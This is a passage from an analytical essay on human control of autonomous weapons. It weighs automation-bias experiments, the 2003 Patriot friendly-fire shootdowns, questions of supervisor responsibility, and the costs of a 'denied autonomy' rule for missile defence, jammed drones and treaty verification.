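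A numerical minimum is still useful because testers can measure five seconds but not "meaningful" or "appropriate" control. Requiring a waiver also makes a commander justify removing people from the decision. A stronger rule would base the minimum on how long trained operators take to judge each type of attack correctly under realistic conditions. It would forbid relying on a veto when the window is shorter than that, except in defence against incoming missiles and shells.

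## Why supervisors fail to stop wrong attacks

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American missile crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an object approaching it. The crew fired and killed two British airmen returning from a mission over Iraq. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a legal minimum decision time of five seconds. The crew had about twelve times that long and still made the wrong decision, so a longer window doesn't guarantee a good one.

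A supervisor who has enough time to stop a wrong attack can still fail to do so for several reasons. One is automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. If a munition's software labels a school bus as a missile launcher, the supervisor may accept the label even though the camera shows a bus, which psychologists call a commission error. If the software correctly identifies a radar but doesn't warn that a bus has stopped beside it, a supervisor who has come to rely on such warnings may make an omission error by not looking. Anyone who watches an uneventful screen for hours can also lose attention, even someone who distrusts the machine. And an alert, sceptical supervisor may still have no grounds to object if the display shows only a symbol and the radio is down.

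These failures need different remedies. Training may make people more sceptical, but it can't put a missing bus on the screen.

### The experiment behind the claim

Much of the evidence for automation bias goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

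Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that signalled these events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six.

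Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts.

Many students seem to have stopped checking the aid even though they knew it was imperfect. On average they estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task made more errors.

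The paper's abstract reports that the students without the aid did better. Over all 100 events, however, the opposite was true:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about eleven more correct responses in the top row and about six fewer in the middle row. Whether the aid helped overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an error in the middle row did twice as much harm as one in the top row, the unaided students would do slightly better. A wrong attack can easily do more than twice the harm of a missed target.

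The students had to press a button to follow a wrong prompt, whereas a supervisor with a veto lets a wrong attack go ahead by doing nothing. If people tend to take the easier course, supervisors might make more errors than the students did, but the experiment didn't test that.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

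### Soldiers, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

More recent experiments use a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. Participants were told that the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

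People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

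But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than chance, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The results therefore show which people tend to follow a computer's advice, but not which people follow it when they shouldn't.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at wrong advice separately in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where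 the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

These rates are far below the 65 per cent in the flying experiment and count against the idea that people defer to computers more or less automatically. But the cadets committed to an answer before receiving advice, which probably made wrong advice easier to resist, whereas a weapon's supervisor usually sees the machine's classification first. The rates also include people whom wrong advice could not mislead because they had already chosen the wrong answer, so the rate must have been somewhat higher among those who started with the right one.

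Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, which is plausible, but they can't establish it. The cadets differed from the civilians in many ways and took the test three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. In the statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

The study also reports "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject good advice from a computer, in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups. This figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the person already agreed with the correct advice.

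Kahn and colleagues tested future officers on pictures of aircraft and call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Neither they nor Horowitz and Kahn gave trained operators a real veto, so a military can't use these experiments to estimate how many wrong attacks its supervisors would stop.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The flying experiment is weak evidence about long, quiet watches, because something happened about every 40 seconds. A person supervising a loitering munition might wait hours for one alert, and even longer for a wrong one. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 alerts and the supervisor judges ten alerts a week, the supervisor will see a wrong one about once every two years.

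A more accurate machine can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update cuts wrong alerts from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but the supervisor then catches only 40 per cent of them instead of 80 per cent. Wrong attacks would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of alerts. But if the software were wrong only once in 1,000 alerts, wrong attacks would be 0.1 per cent of alerts even if the supervisor caught no errors.

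In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla's software failed to pick out the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. The driver, who had been relying on the car's autonomous features, became distracted and did not brake. The crash shows that the risk of death doesn't always keep people attentive, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

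Skitka found no benefit from adding a second person. In another experiment, 48 students did the flying task alone and 48 pairs did it together. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The second member also had a sheet of multiplications to do, so the experiment did not test two people watching full time. People who share a task often leave it to each other, and Skitka cites an earlier study in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

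### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The crew in Kuwait was using Patriot, an American air defence system whose software classifies approaching objects by their flight and other characteristics. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the deaths of the two airmen.

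Their Tornado had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. As it descended, it matched Patriot's target profile for anti-radiation missiles, which was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired when they received no reply.

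The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a better view of the surrounding air traffic would have made the battery crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. If they had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

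Automation bias only partly explains the crew's mistake. The crew trusted a wrong symbol, but they also carried out a check that seemed to confirm it. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. A crew that believes a missile is coming at it also has a powerful reason not to wait. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news release, reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew itself launched the missile.

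Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to an aircraft carrier in an F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as finding that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile", given the reports it had received. The published summary didn't explain why the batteries were wrong. Both used Patriot, so a shared weakness in the software could have produced the same error twice, and their agreement was weaker confirmation than reports from two independent systems would have been.

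The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 sorties. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the eleven American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, hit allied aircraft. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even a very low rate of misclassification can make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets a crew fires at.

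Hawley, of the US Army Research Laboratory, investigated the shootdowns at the request of a general who worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the training courses didn't cover this. Crews practised drills more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, who largely did what the Army had taught them.

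The remedies dealt with both the equipment and the people. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported that work on these recommendations was under way by May 2004. The Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control over Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army later developed a software update to correct many of the problems, and Hawley's laboratory advised the Army on design and training.

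### From controller to onlooker

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study military uses of autonomy, see a wider pattern in air defence, which Watts summarises in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the British Parliament. As automation increased, crews went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. On some occasions, they seem to have lost track of the situation and no longer understood how the system was choosing targets. Watts attributes these problems to the systems' speed, the complexity of their tasks and the demands of supervision.

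Bode and Watts also argue that armed forces' long use of such systems has already shaped what level of human control governments consider appropriate. If governments accept a crew's nominal supervision of an air defence gun, they may come to accept the same for a munition that searches for vehicles and attacks them.

The 2003 shootdowns fit this account well. But accidents show only that crews sometimes lose control, not how often, because nobody publishes a list of the mistakes that crews stopped. Watts also acknowledges that public sources generally don't reveal whether an operator authorised a particular strike.

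Schwarz, a political theorist, thinks the problem lies in how people reason when they work with fast machines, not just in poor training or design. Drawing on work by Noel Sharkey, she distinguishes deliberate reasoning, which is slow and suited to serious moral choices, from the automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, fit fragments of information into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. The faster and more autonomous the machine, the less likely its operator is to deliberate. In Schwarz's view, the operator then becomes one more component of the system and the machine in effect decides what is right, so supervision at machine speed would be a formality.

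She adds that operators often can't tell how the software reached its answer. Researchers once trained a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, to tell wolves from dogs. It learned to look for snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood on snow. An operator who saw only the word "wolf" couldn't know this. A supervisor may likewise not know that a weapon recognises launchers partly by the type of road they park on.

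Schwarz overstates the case when she writes that the imbalance between people and AI systems produces outcomes "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions". The West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, and some of Skitka's students ignored most of the wrong prompts. Her argument is much stronger when a supervisor has a few seconds, an unexplained label and many alerts to judge than when a munition can circle for ten minutes while somebody studies the video. The value of supervision therefore depends on the mission and the equipment, and a supervisor adds very little where conditions are bad.

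### Training, displays and workload

Training is the most commonly proposed remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the experiment with single students and pairs, Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's prompts and another that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong prompts in the first group, 3.31 in the second and 2.59 in the third. Only the third group did significantly better, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

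An order to check is therefore not enough, and explaining the typical mistakes prevents only some of them. Even the best group followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong prompts. The Patriot crew had completed its training, which had taught it to trust the system. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer support in health care, warn that training and new procedures don't address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. An exercise in which trainers plant false targets among real ones would at least give crews practice at rejecting targets. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board similarly asked for confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed the crews about.

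Better displays have some experimental support. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with engine trouble. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varying from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent. This time, with the conflicting evidence and its reliability in front of them, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and generally followed the more reliable source. That suggests that many commission errors happen because people don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they look at it and dismiss it.

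The cadets also took reliability into account. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Adding a warning does much less. In Skitka's experiment, putting the word "Verify" next to each prompt made no difference. A useful display would show the competing evidence, such as the camera image, flight path and nearby friendly aircraft, beside the software's label. It would also need an accurate estimate of the software's reliability, which is difficult to produce. Software may be right 99 per cent of the time on a test range and much less often above a crowded battlefield, and an overstated percentage could make supervisors trust it even more. Even a good display could not have shown the Patriot crew air traffic data that never reached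 the battery.

The fan-out calculations suggest that giving each person fewer weapons to watch should help when alerts compete for attention. A smaller workload wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the crew had a minute and still fired. It can also mean longer quiet periods, which may make it harder to stay attentive. None of these experiments varied the number of weapons that one person supervised, so the case for reducing the number rests mainly on arithmetic and on what is known about overloaded operators.

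### Compared with people working alone

Defenders of automation can fairly object that people make mistakes without it too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Trusting the system would have saved the passengers. A military that trains supervisors to distrust every output could prevent some attacks based on machine errors but cause more in which people reject a correct identification.

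The right comparison is between a person alone, a machine alone and a person supervising a machine, all facing the same targets. In the flying experiment, students with an aid did better overall than those without one, but worse where the aid failed. Patriot intercepted missiles that no unaided crew could have stopped. These are good reasons to use automation against incoming missiles.

They are weaker reasons to let a munition find and attack vehicles unless a person vetoes the attack, because a military could use the same software and require a person's approval before each attack. Requiring approval would not eliminate automation bias, which also affects officers who work from computer-suggested target lists, but it would stop attacks from going ahead by default.

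### When a stop button makes someone answerable

It is unfair to blame a supervisor for failing to stop an attack that he or she had no realistic chance of stopping. Supervised autonomy may therefore not meet Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement that human control should keep somebody answerable, even though there is always a named person who had the power to stop the attack.

Schwarz uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, in which people are responsible only if they know enough, decide by their own reasoning and are free from undue pressure. For a weapon's supervisor, this means having some sign that the attack might be wrong, a way to check, enough time, and training and orders that permit refusal. If a supervisor sees a clear picture of a school bus, has thirty seconds and a working button to stop the attack, and does nothing, they meet all these conditions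 and should answer for the deaths.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had time to intervene, but their screen, the IFF check and their training all pointed towards firing. Much of the responsibility belongs to the people who chose such a broad target profile, left known classification errors out of the training, and put the battery into action before its communications equipment arrived. Because so many people contributed over so many years, it is hard to hold any one of them to account. A stop button can hide this difficulty by making the last person in the chain look like the one who decided.

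Telling operators that they are responsible may not make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on performance. Perhaps careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered warning signs that had never appeared, so an operator's honest account of why an attack seemed right may be unreliable.

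Armed forces could test in advance how much responsibility a supervisor can fairly bear. They could put trained operators through long, realistic shifts, plant wrong targets among the right ones and count how many wrong attacks the operators stop. If operators stop nine in ten, a supervisor who misses an obvious one should have to explain why. If they stop one in ten, the commander who launched the weapon knew that the veto was a weak safeguard and should answer for the attack as if it had been unsupervised.

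## What a denied-autonomy rule secures and what it costs

If trained supervisors stop only one wrong attack in ten, it makes little sense to let a weapon attack unless somebody objects. Denied autonomy instead requires a person to select the target and start the attack, whatever the weapon or mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a most restrictive interpretation of meaningful human control.

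### What the rule forbids

A denied-autonomy rule forbids a machine from selecting the target of an attack or beginning the attack. The rule clearly excludes a munition that searches a road for lorries and attacks them, but it is less clear how it applies when a weapon and a person share these tasks.

A denied-autonomy rule permits a pilot to mark a tank and launch a homing missile that follows the tank and steers itself into it. In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Paul Scharre told diplomats that for more than 70 years armed forces had used weapons nobody can control after launch. The pilot still decides what the missile will destroy, and the missile's narrow view gives it little chance to find anything else. But suppose the tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side. If the missile follows the tractor,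 it has changed the target itself. A complete rule would have to forbid that switch, even if the missile then hits nothing.

The rule also permits software that suggests several targets, as at level 2 of Sharkey's scale, because an officer makes the choice. It forbids level 3, where the software picks one target and waits for approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini distrust level 3 because a person who can only accept or reject the machine's choice has little protection against automation bias. A looser ban would forbid only attacks that nobody has approved:

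| What the machine does | Denied autonomy | Ban on unapproved attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a tank that a pilot has marked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lists ten vehicles, from which an officer chooses | Allowed | Allowed |
| Picks one vehicle and waits for approval | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Attacks matching vehicles unless a supervisor objects | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Attacks matching vehicles inside a box | Forbidden | Forbidden |

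The two rules differ in only one row, but much of the support for denied autonomy is support for the looser ban.

### Chengeta's case

Amoroso and Tamburrini trace the policy to Chengeta's *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017). Chengeta has also served on iPRAW, whose report they cite for boxed autonomy. Chengeta's reasoning is easiest to follow in *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a 2018 post for the European Society of International Law.

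The post's premise is that the law makes people, not machines, responsible for the legal judgements in an attack, which they must make in real time. Criminal liability also depends on what the accused intended, and a court will struggle to establish an operator's intention if the weapon selects a target and releases force without human input. Operators must therefore have enough control for the attack to reflect their intention, and Chengeta concludes that the machine must depend on "human input in real time".

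Chengeta then extends the rule from use to design, arguing that if operators have a legal duty to make all targeting decisions, programmers have a duty not to build a weapon that can make them. Akkus (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, puts this as a test that the weapon should be incapable of selecting or attacking a target without human input. A munition whose autonomous mode can be switched off would fail because it still has the capability.

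"Real time" could be read to exclude homing missiles, which receive no human input after launch. But Chengeta, in *Is existing law adequate to govern autonomous weapon systems?*, says that attackers must keep reviewing a decision until "the final release of force". If the requirement ends at release, a missile that follows a chosen tank meets it. Chengeta also uses the duty of review to argue against boxed autonomy, saying that nobody can adequately programme a decision to attack in advance if the law requires people to keep reconsidering it.

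Chengeta also rejects the "wider loop", the idea that the choices of planners, programmers and commanders add up to human control. Chengeta argues in the ESIL post that each of these people has to meet a separate legal standard, so a programmer's care cannot make up for an operator's lack of control. Some lawyers answer that whoever activates a weapon is responsible for what it does. Chengeta replies that this would mean convicting people of war crimes without proof of intention, which criminal law does not normally allow.

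Chengeta's argument about intention works when a weapon does something its user could not have foreseen. It is much weaker when a commander sends a munition to sink any enemy warship in an empty stretch of ocean, because the commander intends to sink whichever ship the munition finds. The argument therefore justifies forbidding unpredictable attacks, but does not by itself justify forbidding every attack in which a machine selects the target.

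Human Rights Watch's *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016) argues that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to obey the law of war reliably, because reason and judgement are hard to program. Better software could weaken that argument, but not the argument from dignity, which Chengeta made in a 2015 thesis, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems*. The thesis grants that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers dangerous work, would not kill out of anger and might leave a digital record that helps to convict criminals. It still finds them unacceptable without meaningful human control.

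### What campaigners ask for

Chengeta (2020), in *A Critique of the Canberra Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that supporters of a treaty "are not seeking a blanket ban on autonomy" but object to "unbridled autonomy" in selecting and attacking targets. He accepts that human control over a weapon's use can vary with context, but wants a fixed minimum built into every weapon's design. "Unbridled" seems to leave room for some machine selection, so Amoroso and Tamburrini's label, "denied autonomy", is somewhat stricter than Chengeta's position here.

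Campaign groups also mostly ask for less than the full rule. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set out to ban weapons that could select and attack targets "without any human intervention", which doesn't describe a weapon that waits for approval. A 2015 open letter signed by about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers opposed only "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) calls for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons".

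*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, reports that Article 36 wants human control "over individual attacks". One attack can involve several objects, so this may not require a person to choose each one. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* objects to weapons that can select targets "unknown at the time the weapon is deployed". That wording might not cover a drone that strikes targets people programmed into it beforehand.

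The head of the United Nations and the president of the ICRC have jointly appealed for a treaty containing "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They describe the autonomous targeting of human beings as a moral line, which implies a stricter rule for people than for objects. A legal commentary, JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), favors something close to supervised autonomy, in which humans supervise a weapon throughout its operation and can intervene. None of these texts proposes forbidding level 3 for every weapon. The full version of denied autonomy is useful mainly as one end of a scale, and criticisms of it don't necessarily apply to what campaigners propose.

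### What a required human choice secures

Amoroso and Tamburrini say that denied autonomy "undoubtedly" performs all three functions of human control. It is best at protecting moral agency, because any soldier killed under the rule is one whom a human specifically decided to attack. Boxed autonomy can't provide this if the machine picks the soldier, however small the box is.

The rule also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. After a strike on a school bus, investigators can ask the person who chose the bus what the screen showed and why it looked like a target. With a boxed weapon, they would have to ask what a commander could have foreseen hours earlier. But requiring a person to make the choice doesn't guarantee meaningful control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever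 a light comes on. That person fires every shot but has no meaningful control over any of them. Roff and Moyes likewise don't count it as control when someone presses "fire" at a computer's prompting without understanding the situation.

The rule's great advantage as a fail-safe is that the weapon does not attack if the operator says nothing. Somebody also has to consider the target at the time of the attack, and may notice the bus. But the Patriot crew in Kuwait and the Yugiri's gunnery officer both made the choice themselves and still brought down friendly aircraft, so "undoubtedly" is too strong a word for the rule as a fail-safe.

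### Twenty missiles and two operators

The rule's clearest disadvantage is in missile defence. Suppose 20 missiles approach a ship at once, and the decision to intercept each one must be made within the same 40 seconds. An operator who needs 12 seconds to judge a missile and approve its interception can finish three decisions in that time, and the fourth would come eight seconds too late.

| Operators | Interceptions approved | Missiles left unanswered |
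|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 |

The table assumes that operators divide the missiles perfectly, never judging the same one twice, and that the missiles arrive together. If they came six seconds apart, two operators could take alternate missiles and keep up indefinitely, but an attacker who knows the rule would prefer to send them together.

Extra operators can solve the problem in the table, but they cannot help against faster missiles. If the window is ten seconds and each decision takes 12, no number of operators can approve a shot in time. Requiring approval for each shot would amount to a ban on vehicle defences such as Trophy.

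Not all 14 unanswered missiles would necessarily hit the ship, since some may miss or follow decoys. The ship's defences also have limits. If they could engage only 12 missiles in automatic mode, eight would go unanswered even without the rule, so the rule would prevent six interceptions rather than 14. Losing even six would be terrible, because one missile can kill dozens of sailors.

A defender of the rule might let one officer approve the whole salvo in a single decision. An officer who sees 20 tracks and orders the crew to shoot them all down has arguably selected 20 targets, even if the software decides which interceptor goes to which missile. This could preserve much of the ship's defence without breaking the rule. But 12 seconds for 20 tracks leaves 0.6 seconds each, too little time to notice that one is a friendly aircraft, so the officer's approval would be close to automatic.

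### Weapons that armies have long accepted

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to denied autonomy mainly because it would rule out defences like these. They borrow their wording from Horowitz and Scharre, who complained of an idealised version of human control "divorced from the reality of warfare" and from weapons that people have long accepted.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote two years before Chengeta's article and were criticizing a different position. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey co-founded, had proposed minimum standards that would require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back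 a rock after throwing it.

Those examples don't count against denied autonomy, because neither a rock nor a missile that follows a chosen tank chooses whom to hit. The part of the objection about supervised defences, which at least 30 countries have, does apply. Horowitz and Scharre say these defences have existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality. They think states are unlikely to adopt any definition of control that rules out uncontroversial weapons, especially ones that make civilian deaths less likely.

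Low risk is a better argument than long use for allowing guns that shoot at incoming shells, although their long use is evidence that the risk is low. Armies also used anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century before many states agreed in 1997 to ban them, and Human Rights Watch points out that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack human control. But mines have killed enormous numbers of civilians, whereas these guns usually protect people.

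ICRAC accepted something similar in 2014, while calling for tight control elsewhere. It put simple defences in a separate category of weapons that "Sense and React to Military Objects" (SARMO). In the passage Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, these weapons repeat a small set of defined actions in predictable, uncluttered surroundings, with very little risk to civilians. They are "fixed base, even on Naval vessels", and people watch them constantly and can shut them down quickly.

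ICRAC's conditions combine a small box with a supervisor, so even one of the strongest opponents of autonomous weapons concedes that this combination is hardly problematic in the right place. A year later, ICRAC was still urging states to negotiate a pre-emptive prohibition of autonomous weapons. The category also lets advocates of denied autonomy answer the case of the 20 missiles by exempting defence against objects and forbidding machine selection for everything else.

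The exemption needs careful wording. Trophy travels on a vehicle, so it isn't "fixed base" in any ordinary sense, and it may operate in a crowded street. The naval version of Phalanx can fire at fast boats, which carry people. "Defence" can be interpreted even more loosely, because an army could say that a munition that searches a hundred villages for missile launchers is defending a city. A narrower exemption would cover only projectiles flying towards the place the weapon protects.

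Even a rule that lets machines attack only projectiles wouldn't prevent every death, because a weapon can mistake an aircraft for a projectile. Patriot's software classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so such a rule wouldn't have protected it. The exemption for projectiles is therefore safest for weapons that engage only objects no crewed aircraft could resemble, such as artillery shells.

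### Drones that lose their link

Jamming is a harder problem for the rule because it affects attacks on vehicles and people as well as defence against missiles. If an enemy cuts a drone's radio link before the pilot has found a target, no human can choose one, and the rule requires the drone to abandon the attack.

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to fly small attack drones. Some drones avoid jamming by unreeling a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's video and commands. Others carry software that locks onto an object the pilot has marked and flies the last stretch alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from a tank needs about 11 seconds to reach it. Nobody can stop the drone during those seconds, but the pilot has already chosen the tank, so the drone counts as a slow homing missile under the rule.

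Machine selection is a different response to jamming, and there is less public evidence about how often it happens. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Russia's Lancet loitering munition as one that identifies targets independently and crashes into them. The paper says that the Lancet "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting and that Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. It also lists Ukraine's Saker Scout, a small quadcopter, among the deployed systems with documented AI or unmanned capabilities. Wide use of a drone doesn't show how often its software, rather than its pilot, picked the target. Video of a strike doesn't show which of them did, because both kinds of attack look the same at the end.

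Whether the rule treats homing as autonomy matters a great deal to an army deciding whether it could accept the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 50 of them, 20 before the pilot has found a target and 30 during the final approach. The army would lose all 50 attacks if the rule forbade homing, but only 20 if it forbade just machine selection of targets. Reports that AI helps drones survive jamming are therefore weak evidence against denied autonomy unless they distinguish homing from machine selection.

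Scharre told the diplomats that an unmanned aircraft without communications could still carry out surveillance or strike fixed targets that people had approved beforehand. With even a slow link, a person could authorise attacks on targets that appear during the mission. Scharre considers the case for an autonomous weapon strongest when communication is impossible and a military wants to hunt mobile targets or have an unmanned vehicle defend itself.

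Drones remain partly usable under jamming, but the loss is still serious for some armies. A country facing a larger invader may depend on stopping vehicles where the jamming is worst. It can use cables, which limit a drone's range and can snag, or fly relay aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down. Otherwise its drones return without attacking, or crash.

Supporters of the rule can reply that the law of war already makes commanders give up useful attacks, and that even Roorda would have them hold back when in doubt. Denied autonomy extends this restraint to attacks that might have been lawful, because nobody can check them. The reply is persuasive for a road full of refugees, but much less so for a field that holds only tanks, where giving up the attack protects hardly anyone.

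### How anyone would know

A ban also has to deter states that would rather break it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may switch between a mode in which people authorise attacks and one in which AI carries them out, depending on the mission. An inspector would find the same airframe, camera and warhead in either mode.

Chengeta wants states to add a "fixed, verifiable minimum level of human control" to the tests they apply when reviewing new weapons. States now test whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, causes needless suffering or seriously damages the environment. A weapon could pass all these tests and still choose its own targets. A rule about design is easier to check than a rule about use, because reviewers can examine the weapon's capabilities without knowing what happened in a particular battle.

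However, permitted weapons may contain most of the forbidden capability. Software that can track a marked tank as it turns and passes behind trees must contain a good deal of information about what tanks look like. A programmer might need to make only a modest change for it to search for tanks as well, so an update after a munition is approved could invalidate the reviewers' findings. Suppliers can forbid such changes by contract, but that doesn't bind an army that writes its own software.

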